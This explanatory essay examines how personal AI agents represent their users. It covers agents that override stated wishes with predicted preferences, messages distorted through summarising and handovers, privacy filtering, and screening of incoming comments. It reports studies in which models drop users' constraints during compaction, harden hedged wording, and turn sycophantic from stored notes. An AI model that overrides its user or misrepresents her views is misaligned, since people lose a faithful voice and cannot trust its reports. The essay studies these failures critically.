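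That makes the proxy a delegate, and testers can check it against real votes, as Hall's class did with its students. A more ambitious proposal would have proxies vote as investors would if they had far more time and knowledge. It borrows from "extrapolated volition", the idea in AI alignment of serving the wishes people would have if they were better informed and more rational. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* says that how to evaluate such predictions is an open problem, because the tester must not assume there is one correct preference.

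A fair test would have to give some people the time and knowledge. The agent would record and seal its prediction before Ana read the traffic study, heard from the study's critics and voted. Somebody would have to set the reading list and time limit beforehand, because otherwise the agent could explain away a wrong prediction by saying she hadn't read enough. The agent shouldn't write the briefing, since a persuasive summary could sway her towards the vote it had predicted.

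Overall accuracy would be a misleading score. If people keep their original view on 80 percent of questions after a briefing, an agent that always predicts "no change" is right 80 percent of the time without any insight into anyone. The informative cases are those where the agent predicts a reversal. On a yes-or-no vote, the agent is right if the person changes her view and wrong if she keeps it, so overriding people represents them better than following their stated views only if more than half of the predicted reversals happen. If an agent predicts twenty reversals and nine occur, overriding all twenty people would represent nine of them better and misrepresent eleven. Testers should also compare the agent with a crude rule that everyone moves towards the model's default, because an agent that can't predict better than that rule is presenting the model's opinion as the user's.

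No such test exists yet for personal agents. The thirty-year welfare scores in the voting experiment would be even harder to check, because no one can observe the alternative future.

### When the user disagrees with herself

A user's wishes can conflict as well as be ill-informed, and more information doesn't always resolve the conflict. A man who bets on football most nights and regrets it most mornings might tell his agent on Sunday that he wants to stop. At one in the morning on Tuesday, he might tell it to find the best odds on a match in Brazil and stake £200. Both wishes are his, and the agent can't satisfy both by betting £100 instead.

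In 1978, the economist Thomas Schelling treated this kind of problem as a game between a person's present and future selves, who want different things. For example, someone who wants to diet might hide the biscuits so that they don't eat them when they get hungry at midnight. Such precautions are called commitment devices. The best-known example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

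*Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, by Michael Schrage of MIT's Sloan School of Management, applies Schelling's idea to AI agents. Schrage worries that a perfectly loyal agent will serve the wrong side of its user, whereas economists usually worry that an agent will be disloyal. Unless somebody arranges otherwise, the agent serves whichever self is typing. In one of his examples, a finance chief clears seventeen recommendations from an agent after midnight because she wants to go to bed. She approves or rejects them all herself, but her tired self isn't the one who set the company's priorities.

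Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions that the user writes in a calm moment. Under the charter, the latest instruction doesn't automatically outrank earlier commitments. In another example, the finance chief has told the agent to flag any supplier's contract that renews at more than 5 percent above the old price. At eleven at night she orders it to push such a contract through anyway. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her. For important decisions, it asks her what has changed (an assumption, the measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off) rather than just asking her to confirm. If nothing has changed, it points that out.

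In Schrage's account, the charter has authority because the user wrote it after reflection, at some distance from temptation, and with a willingness to judge it by its results. Schrage doesn't claim that the earlier self is the real one. The paper offers no experiment, so it is unknown whether people would write good charters or put up with them. Schrage concedes that many people would find it exhausting to deliberate constantly over their several selves, and that an agent that simply does things may be a relief. Schrage therefore proposes that the agent carry out most actions directly and apply the charter only to decisions of real consequence.

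### Obey the latest instruction, obey an earlier rule, or ask?

Schrage underrates the case for obeying the latest instruction. Doing so makes the agent predictable, and new instructions often reflect new information. Ana's opposition is newer than her support, so an agent that stuck to her older statements would overrule the view she reached after thinking about her father.

One objection to pure obedience is that it serves the user's impulses. The man with the betting habit used to have to find his card, log in and compare odds, and he might have given up at any point. An obedient agent removes those steps and finds him better odds. A defender of obedience can answer that the agent should also obey instructions the man gives in advance. If he can order it on Sunday to refuse bets after dark, it can deal with his impulses without a theory of what is good for him.

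This is the case for setting rules in advance, and it is a strong one for betting. The rule could let him lower his limit at once but make him wait two days to raise it. A wish that survives two days is more likely to be a change of mind than an impulse. But waiting isn't neutral when there is a deadline. Schrage describes the agent with the supplier's contract as neither complying nor refusing, but if the offer expires at midnight, waiting amounts to a refusal. The charter should specify which outcome the user prefers.

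Rules also fail when the earlier self was wrong. Someone might tell her agent to help her stay in her marriage and, a year later, have good reasons to leave. Schrage calls this danger freezing the user, because an agent that holds her to an outdated picture of herself keeps her from changing. Nobody can write a rule for everything, either. Ana has none about street closures, and if she had written "act in my long-term interests", she would have let the agent act as her trustee without deciding anything about Mill Street.

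Asking works best for her. The agent could write, "You told me to oppose the closure. According to the traffic study, cars could still drop people at the door. Does that change your answer?" It should attach the study and the best criticism of it, since its choice of facts could otherwise steer her. If she still says no, perhaps because she doesn't trust the town to keep its promise, the agent has learned something it hadn't predicted. The exchange resembles what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls deliberative accountability, in which representatives and the people they represent question each other to find out whether they still agree.

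Asking also helps with views that are only half formed. *Democracy on Mars 3* notes that a vote doesn't show whether someone has held an opinion for years or settled on it that morning, whereas a language model could find out in conversation. A student in *Training AI to Govern for Us* asked his agent how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered yet. It replied that he didn't want restrictions, only transparency. He had never put it that way and thought it was exactly right. In other sessions, the class felt more like they were letting the model think for them. A user's approval of a well-phrased guess is therefore weaker evidence of her view than what she says before seeing one.

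Asking the man at one in the morning has almost none of the value of information calculated earlier, because the agent already knows what he will say. Asking him at breakfast would be much more useful. Schrage's question about what has changed is better than "Are you sure?" because "I feel lucky" is not a changed constraint, though a determined person will soon learn to invent one.

These answers suit different situations, and an agent could combine them. It would carry out ordinary instructions, hold the user to rules she made about a temptation she had named, and ask when it thinks she is missing something that would change her mind. If Ana's agent couldn't reach her before the consultation closed, it should submit her opposition, because she told it to and the only reason not to is an untested prediction.

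This leaves little room for a trustee, and some would say it should leave none. They object to paternalism, arguing that adults are entitled to bet, or to oppose a street closure, for bad reasons, and that a helper who overrules them for their own good treats them as children. The overruling wouldn't be neutral either, since in the voting experiment it fell hardest on people who disagreed with the model.

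The best reply is that some people have no wish to overrule. An investor who will never read a shareholder proposal has no considered opinion to give up when a proxy votes for her, and leaving the vote to a fund manager shows her no more respect. She can authorise her agent to use its judgement in that area, ask for its reasons and take the authority back. Fulay and colleagues also want such deference to be explicit. Her consent doesn't remove the drift, because she may not notice it, so the test of predicted reversals should still apply to her agent. The reply doesn't cover Ana, because she gave an instruction about the very question at issue.

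A man who bets every night and has never asked for help is a harder case. Gwern requires a guardian angel not to guide its user in any way that doesn't derive from the user, but also to help the user develop his ideals and not settle for stasis. If the man has said he wants to stop, the agent can follow both principles by helping him do so. If he hasn't, the agent has little to develop unless it supplies the ideal itself, which the first principle forbids.

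There is an important difference between declining to help him and preventing him from acting. An agent that won't place the bet leaves him free to place it himself, much as a friend might refuse to lend him money. Freezing his bank account would take the choice away, which is hard to defend based only on a prediction, without his prior consent. The agent can also do neither, and instead raise the subject on a Sunday morning, show him how much betting has cost him that month and offer to hold him to a limit he chooses. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes roughly this kind of assistant, a patient coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. He may still say no, but the agent will then know what he wants after thinking it over, not just what he wants on impulse.

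## What changes when the agent speaks for the user?

After an agent correctly identifies what Ana wants, it still has to put it into words. Suppose she tells it, "I'm probably for closing Mill Street, as long as a car can still drop my dad at my door." Forwarding that sentence to the consultation would preserve her meaning. But agents usually write something new to fit a form, save space, protect the user's privacy or sound more official. The table shows four ways this could distort her sentence.

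| Distortion | What the consultation receives | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Probably for closing Mill Street." | Her condition has gone. |
| Addition | "Probably for closing Mill Street, as long as permit holders can still drive in." | Ana never mentioned permits, and her father doesn't have one. |
| Smoothing | "Closing Mill Street would improve safety, though accessibility remains an important consideration." | Her condition has become a polite remark, and "probably" has gone. |
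| Build-up over handovers | "Probably supports closure if drop-offs stay" becomes "Supports closure, has access concerns", then "Supports closure". | Each step looks harmless, but the result has lost both her doubt and her condition. |

### Losing the condition

When a conversation fills an agent's context window, the agent replaces the conversation with a summary and continues from there, a step developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Language models listed 269 instructions users had given before a compaction and checked which ones the next summary kept. The summaries lost 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone and 35.9 percent of those about how to work.

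Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without knowing a limit, but it needs the limit to continue correctly. Ana's sentence is similar, because the agent needs her support for the closure to fill in the form, and the drop-off is a limit on that support. The result concerns software instructions rather than political opinions, but it suggests that an agent is more likely to lose her condition than her support.

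Asking the model to keep such limits didn't solve the problem. In another of their tests, coding agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, and the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. The first summary still left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two, because each summary drew on the one before. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51, so better models may shrink the problem.

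A coding agent can often recover a lost requirement by rereading its files. When a limit exists only in the conversation, there is no file to recover it from, so a personal agent has good reason to save Ana's sentence word for word.

### Adding what people usually mean

A request rarely contains everything a finished message needs, so the agent fills the gaps. *CLEAR* (2025) examines how language models improve people's arguments. In a manual check of ten texts from each of its datasets, Llama 3.1, now an old model, made up additional references when the original text already cited some.

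Models may also supply their own grounds for a judgement. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, chosen because each had one review by a person and one that a detection tool attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to models mentioned reproducibility 136 percent more often than the human reviews, and clarity less often. The reviewers who submitted them may well have agreed with them fully, but the choice of criteria seems to have come from the model.

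In the same way, Ana's agent might defend the closure by citing air quality, which she has never mentioned. The council could then conclude that a ban on diesel cars would satisfy her just as well, although it wouldn't make the walk to school any safer.

### Drifting towards the typical

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 had no AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. People who had the model write much of their text produced neutral essays 68.9 percent more often than the control group. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

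Since participants decided how much to use the model, those with weaker opinions may have used it more. Another of the studies avoids this problem by having students and models revise the same drafts. Students wrote 86 essays about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after feedback from an expert. Three models received the same drafts and feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues turned all the versions into vectors and measured how far each revision had moved from its draft. The models' revisions moved further than the students' and mostly in the same direction, while the students' moved in various directions.

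Vectors also respond to changes in style, so this doesn't mean that the models changed every author's opinion. But they clearly changed some, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps" from the second. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such reversals but don't report how many there were.

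Changes in meaning may be rare when an agent rewords what a user wrote. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished claims from academic writing under an instruction to preserve the meaning, and human annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon. But the annotators disagreed about which claims had changed, so a user who checks her agent's wording may not find it easy to tell whether it still means the same thing.

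Smaller shifts, such as the loss of Ana's "probably", seem to be much more common. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5 to 64 percent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. For sentences from radiology reports, the range was 24 to 38 percent. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the certainty. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

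Belem and colleagues then told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty. The share of altered paraphrases fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent on average, and increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. That balance would help a town that only needed its residents' average confidence to be accurate, but it does little for Ana, whose own sentence may still sound too firm. Using a larger model didn't reliably fix the problem either. When the task was to rewrite findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 altered fewer sentences than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (55.7 against 74.8 percent), but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

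None of these experiments involved a personal agent that knew its user. A good profile might reduce the drift, or it might give the model more material to add.

### Several handovers

Ana's sentence may be rewritten several times before the council sees anything. The agent might make a note of it, later summarise many such notes, and then draft an entry, which the town's pooling system condenses again. Researchers study such chains with a version of the telephone game, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In an early example, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran six models, all now obsolete, through chains of 50 rewrites. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not meaning. Models pulled a text more strongly towards their own defaults when the instructions were looser, allowing them to take inspiration from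 the text or continue it, than when they had to rephrase it.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and repeated this for 100 handovers. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 handovers. The name of the city always survived, but hedged phrases had a half-life of one handover. Another text set out three views on data privacy. After 100 handovers, an average of fewer than one remained, and 41 percent of the texts no longer mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. Ana's sentence consists largely of a hedge and a trade-off, so it is the kind of message that loses the most.

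The result was very different when Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, instructed models to pass on a complete work brief. Each brief contained twelve made-up facts, including names, deadlines and prohibitions, and models passed it on six times. A strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts, whatever the format. It kept every fact when the prompt also told it to leave none out and to repeat names and numbers verbatim. A tiny model with 1.5 billion weights kept 61 to 82 percent.

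Zeng's chains were much shorter, and a deadline is easier to preserve than a "probably". But the hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study started disappearing almost at once, so chain length can't explain the whole difference. The prompts probably matter more, because Ghafouri and Ferrara invited the model to select what to pass on and Zeng told it not to. An agent asked to "summarise Ana's position" will therefore lose more of it than one asked to pass it on.

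Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the tiny model's chains. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format, but Zeng detected no damage to the other facts. This result partly answers the Collective Intelligence Project's worry that small misreadings grow as agents pass work along. An error in a fact that other facts depend on, such as whether Ana supports the closure at all, could still do more harm.

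Both studies found that tentative wording, like Ana's, tends to become firmer, though their overall results on certainty seem to conflict. Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing of medical sentences mostly raised certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20 percent of cases after one rewrite and in 40 percent after five. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ten converged on moderate confidence.

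When agents hand work along a chain, much of the loss comes from summarising summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested agents on 56 small games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models tested learned less in the chain. When each agent could read the full record of earlier rounds before writing its note, instead of just the previous note, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was largest, with notes no longer than before. Telling agents to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

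Liu's notes were about rules the agents had worked out, not anyone's wishes. Still, the remedy seems likely to work for wishes too, because Salle and colleagues also saw losses compound when each summary was based on the previous one. Ana's agent should write her entry from her original messages, not from its latest summary of her.

### Leaving details out on purpose

An agent may also withhold details deliberately to protect the user's privacy, or someone else's. Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Ana's father told her about his hips as a member of the family. He would expect her to tell his doctor, but he would be surprised to find his diagnosis in a public consultation. So the agent can't simply label a fact "private" or "public". Flemings, Fawaz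 and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, describe each flow of information by five parameters, shown here with Ana's case:

- The type of data: arthritis in both hips.
- The subject, or the person whom the data concerns: her father.
- The sender: Ana's agent.
- The recipient: the town, or the company that runs the general model.
- The transmission principle, meaning the purpose and any conditions: to find out about access to the street, for example, provided that the recipient doesn't keep the data.

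A change in any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

One way to apply such norms is to put a small local model between the user and the remote one. The local model runs on Ana's device, rewrites her request without the private details, sends it, and adapts the answer to her situation. Flemings and colleagues mention two related approaches. Ngong and colleagues used language models to reduce the private information in a prompt, and Bagdasarian and colleagues built a module that passes on only the data needed for the task.

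The difficulty is that the answer may depend on what the local model removes. It could send any of these three questions:

1. "My father has arthritis in both hips. Can our neighbour still drop him at my door on Mill Street every Thursday?"
2. "Can a driver without a permit enter a closed street to drop off someone who can't walk far?"
3. "How do street closures affect older residents?"

Question 1 reveals the most, while question 3 reveals almost nothing but probably won't get a helpful answer. Question 2 is the best because it leaves out the diagnosis, the family and the weekly routine but keeps everything that affects the answer. A test of such a system therefore has to measure both how many private details get through and how much worse the answer becomes, since counting only leaks would favour question 3. The person or model grading the answer also needs to see Ana's original question,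 because an answer to question 3 could look excellent on its own.

Writing question 2 requires knowing that permits matter, which may become clear only from the answer. The local model could first send the remote model a general question about what determines whether a car may enter a closed street. The reply might list permits, hours and the purpose of the trip. The local model would then check these against the profile on the device, so her father's details would never leave it. This works well when the answer is a set of rules, but less well for something like medical advice, where the remote model needs to consider the details together.

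The local model also has to be good enough at rewriting, and a model that fits on a home device is usually weaker than the remote one. Zeng's tiny local model lost between 18 and 39 percent of the facts in six handovers. Better local models exist, but the design still leaves the most delicate rewriting to the weaker model.

### Learning what the user would share

People differ in what they are willing to share, so general norms go only so far. Flemings and colleagues tried to infer a user's decisions from earlier ones. Their system, ARIEL, works in four steps:

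1. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity, recipients by trust, and so on. It relies on the user's past decisions where it can and on general norms elsewhere.
2. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. It applies a simple logic. If the user let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, she would also let it have part of the number for the same purpose. If she refused to share something with a trusted recipient, she would refuse to share it with a less trusted one.
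4. If several past decisions apply, the majority wins. If none applies or there is a tie, ARIEL asks the user.

Flemings and colleagues tested this on two surveys, one about smart home assistants and one about student records, in which people had judged whether various flows of data were acceptable. For each of 802 people, the researchers gave the system 60 of that person's judgements and had it predict ten more. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the system approves most of the requests that the user would approve and few that she wouldn't.

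Personal history improved GPT-5's score on the smart home survey. The model scored 27.1 with no information about people's norms, 58.4 with a list of general norms, and 79.0 with the person's own past judgements. ARIEL raised the score to 87.4.

ARIEL's largest reduction in error, 40.6 percent, came in the student survey, where GPT-5 scored 84.8 with ARIEL and 74.4 with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to abstain. But ARIEL referred 47 percent of those requests back to the user, while the ordinary prompt referred only 2 percent. On just the requests that ARIEL answered, GPT-5 scored 82.0 with a prompt that contained the same past judgements and didn't let it abstain. So most of the improvement came from referring hard cases to the user, and ARIEL's logic added about three points.

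Recognising hard cases is valuable because a wrong disclosure is difficult to take back, but a user who has to decide almost half of all requests is still interrupted often. Flemings and colleagues also found that half of a sample of 20 errors came from faulty rankings, often because something like "housemates" had appeared only once or twice in the person's history.

In each survey, the data always belonged to the same kind of person, the assistant's user in one and a student in the other. In Ana's case, the arthritis is her father's, and her past decisions about her own data don't establish what he would accept.

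### Checking the message before it goes

Some precautions take none of Ana's time. The agent can save her exact words, draft from them, and follow an instruction to pass on every condition. A second model can compare the draft with her original, but this check can fail. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that rejected a rewrite that changed only "often" to "always", but approved a broader rewrite containing the same change, calling the change minor. With a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite too. One example is weak evidence, but a checklist takes little effort to add, and Ana's could cover conditions, reasons, names, numbers and how sure she sounds.

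The agent could also attach her own words to what it writes. This takes little effort, since she has already typed them, and it lets the council check the agent's version against them. But it doesn't help if the pooling system reads only the agent's version, and it can undo the privacy protection, because her sentence mentions her father. When the agent speaks from her profile on a subject she has never discussed, there are no words to attach, so it should mark the view as its own inference.

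Showing Ana each message before sending it is the most direct check, but it takes the most attention. If her agent sent 30 messages a day and she spent 20 seconds on each, checking them would take ten minutes a day, or about 60 hours a year. She would probably tire of this and start approving messages with less care, and even careful reading may not be enough. Human readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study rated text that had passed through the chain as more credible and polished than the original, although they remembered fewer facts from it.

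The agent could show the user's sentence next to its own and mark what it left out, added or made firmer. Checking this comparison would be a better use of the user's time than reading only the finished message. The agent could reserve these comparisons for messages that affect other people or that the user can't take back, and send routine questions to the general model without asking for review.

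The consultation entry is worth those 20 seconds. Ana's sentence is also short enough that the agent barely needs to write anything. It could submit her words as they are or, if she wants to protect her dad's privacy, change "my dad" to "a visitor who can't walk far" and ask her to approve the change.

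## What does the agent keep from the user?

Ana's agent also controls what comes back to her. It can block a message, rank it so low that she never scrolls to it, summarise it or reword it. She needs some of this help, because if 400 residents comment on Mill Street, she will read perhaps ten comments, and something has to choose them.

### The case for screening

Gwern wants agents to screen every message because he expects fakes to outpace people's ability to spot them. His examples include a Reddit hoax about a food delivery company, in which a supposed whistleblower backed up a viral post with AI-generated evidence. He already ignores more and more emails from strangers and has stopped relying on whole areas of social media for information. So people without a good filter use a crude one, as his great-aunt did when she kept her voicemail full, which blocked both scammers and Gwern.

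The research organisation Forethought aims more broadly to help people make choices they would still endorse later, and sketches tools for this called "angels on the shoulder". One is a recommender that selects posts and articles partly by which earlier ones the user said were worthwhile when asked a few days later. The user could also steer it in plain words, such as "I'm looking to be challenged today". Another tool prepares a briefing before a decision, gives a confidence level for each point and lets the user expand any part. A third detects when the user is tired or rushed and about to do something she may regret, and responds with anything from a faint visual cue to an explicit warning.

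Forethought expects platforms funded by advertising to resist such recommenders, and it admits that people may be poor judges of what was useful to them. It also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices.

Ordinary chatbots already recognise some kinds of propaganda well. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the false premise. Huo reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.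 But every question rested on a false story, so the test couldn't measure how often a chatbot would reject a true one.

### Errors the user never sees

A filter's more worrying error is rejecting true or useful messages, because the user gets no sign of it. Suppose Ana receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are scams. Her agent blocks 95 of the scams and only nine of the 900 genuine messages. She complains about the five scams that got through, but she can't complain about the nine genuine messages because she never saw them. If the agent learns from her complaints, it will become stricter and block more genuine messages.

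Accurate information can mislead too if someone else selects it. One of Gwern's epigraphs, from *The Lord of the Rings*, describes Denethor looking into a seeing-stone that shows him only what his enemy permits. Much of what he learns is useful, but the selection drives him to despair. Gwern worries about hostile outsiders, but a user's own filter can mislead her in the same way.

Suppose Ana posts in favour of the street closure on the town's website, mentions her father's visits, and asks her agent to hide abuse. Someone replies: "Typical smug cyclist. Enjoy your quiet street when your dad has a stroke and the ambulance is stuck behind the bollards." The agent hides the comment, as she asked. The other opponents write politely about parking, so Ana concludes that the dispute is about parking. She never sees the best argument against her view, which is that the bollards could delay an ambulance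 for her father.

A filter for tone would mostly hide comments from people who disagree with Ana, because nearly all the abuse she gets will come from them. Those with the most to lose may be the angriest. The agent could do better by removing the insult and keeping the argument, as in "An angry commenter says bollards could delay an ambulance." It should keep the original one tap away, because rewording an objection can also weaken it.

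### What summaries leave out

The agent will usually condense comments rather than hide them. The largest recent test of how AI assistants handle news had discouraging results, though it tested ordinary assistants, and the models are now more than a year old. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pew Research Center reports that 81 percent of the 3,000 answers had some kind of problem. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* puts the share with a significant problem at 45 percent. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing faults, and 20 percent contained invented details and outdated information.

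An agent that filters information for a user has to judge what matters as well as get the facts right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that could get the facts right while failing on context and judgement.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on a task closer to Ana's case, summarising public opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and rated summaries against them. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to score further summaries.

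To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Summaries represented those who thought so less well than other respondents, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap on tariffs is about as large as the typical difference between the best and worst models. When the researchers split people at random instead, the gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain it.

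People in the self-described minority often wrote hesitantly, which may have made their points easier to overlook. A second method identified opinions with unusual content, and these also scored worse, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. The ambulance comment would probably belong in this group if only one resident had raised it. The losses are small on average, but the average doesn't show whether one decisive objection survives. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.48.

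A reader may not notice such a gap even when she has seen the original. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno in which two consumer AI systems summarised short clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. When people read a summary that got a detail wrong, their memory of the clip shifted to match the summary. Ana won't have read most of the comments, so she would have even less to check a summary against.

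### How a filter learns to agree

An agent that ranks comments by Ana's past approval can hide opposing views from her even if she is fairly open-minded. Suppose she has given a thumbs-up to 80 percent of the comments that support the closure, as she does, and 40 percent of those that oppose it. If the agent has no other information, it predicts that she is more likely to approve of any supporting comment than any opposing one. If there are 200 supporting comments, the top ten will all support the closure.

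Forethought's delayed ratings would help only if they changed the order. If Ana's ratings a few days later were 70 and 65 percent, the top ten would stay the same, and the agent would need a separate rule, such as reserving three of the ten places for opposing views.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can also affect how the agent words what it shows. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, in each of which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The table shows how often a model's answer gave no hint that the user was in the wrong, and how this changed when the model also had a student's conversations or a profile built from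 them.

| Model | No context (%) | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with stored profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile did far more harm than the long conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. Neither had much effect on GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test. In a separate test with two of the models, political explanations moved towards the user's views, but only when the model could infer them.

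*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that stored notes can be worse than full conversations because they tend to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. An agent that had once explained to Ana that bollards can delay ambulances might therefore store only "Ana believes ambulances will be fine". The study added three commercial memory systems to ordinary models and tested them after simulated chats in which a user had expressed a mistaken belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one in 5.7 percent of cases when it had the full chat, and in 18.1 to 41.2 percent when it had stored notes, depending on the memory system. On science questions, the rate never rose above 3.7 percent.

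*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two actual personal agents, OpenClaw and the similar Hermes-Agent, each with 16 models. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a dubious claim in one chat, then asked neutral questions in a new one. The claim could reach the new chat only through notes the agent had chosen to write. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent wrote one that told them to catalogue and keep everything.

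Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent where it hadn't. The gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so differences between tasks don't explain it. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a fact. The latest models did much better overall, but saving the claim still raised how often they relied on it from 16.8 to 40.8 percent.

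Whether personalisation makes a model yield to the user's views can depend on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) gave nine ordinary chatbots descriptions of invented users. The models became warmer and more deferential in tone. They challenged the assumptions in users' questions more often when giving personal advice, but became more open to the user's position when debating as equals. An agent that acts as Ana's adviser may therefore serve her better than one that acts as her friend, though nobody has tested this with a real agent and its user over months.

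### Do AI answers narrow what people read?

The best evidence on reading suggests the opposite, but it comes from answers that weren't personalised. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a late-2024 experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's archive. Some saw the usual list of articles, while others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

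Readers with AI answers spread their attention over the equivalent of 5.55 equally covered topics, compared with 4.58 for the rest. They also took in 69 percent more information on widely read topics, so they had more in common with one another. The answers themselves produced most of this effect. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' attention was no more or less concentrated than before. The researchers measured topics rather than viewpoints, so Ana could read about six topics and see only one side of each. They warn that AI answers may omit qualifications or obscure disagreement.

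Chat can also narrow a search. In an experiment with a catalogue of live events, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found that AI chat led people to look in fewer of the catalogue's three sections (music, sports, and arts and theatre). People ask for what they expect to find, and the results match those expectations.

It may help if the AI system starts the conversation. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a small study, measured the increase in the variety of content people explored. Variety rose by 1.24 bits when the AI system opened the conversation, 0.43 bits when the user did, and 0.12 bits with a passive feed. One extra bit is like doubling the number of equally explored topics. Only 14 people used the version in which the AI system spoke first, but the result suggests that Ana's agent could usefully make a habit of raising things she hasn't thought to ask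 about, such as the ambulance question.

### Ways to check the filter

The simplest safeguard is a log of everything the agent removed. The log in Gwern's design is append-only, so the agent can add entries but can't rewrite them. To be useful here, it would have to hold the original messages as well as the agent's summaries. If Ana discovered a problem, the log would help her find out what had happened, and a newer model could search it for old mistakes. But she probably wouldn't read it unprompted. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and a list of blocked messages is less inviting than a source.

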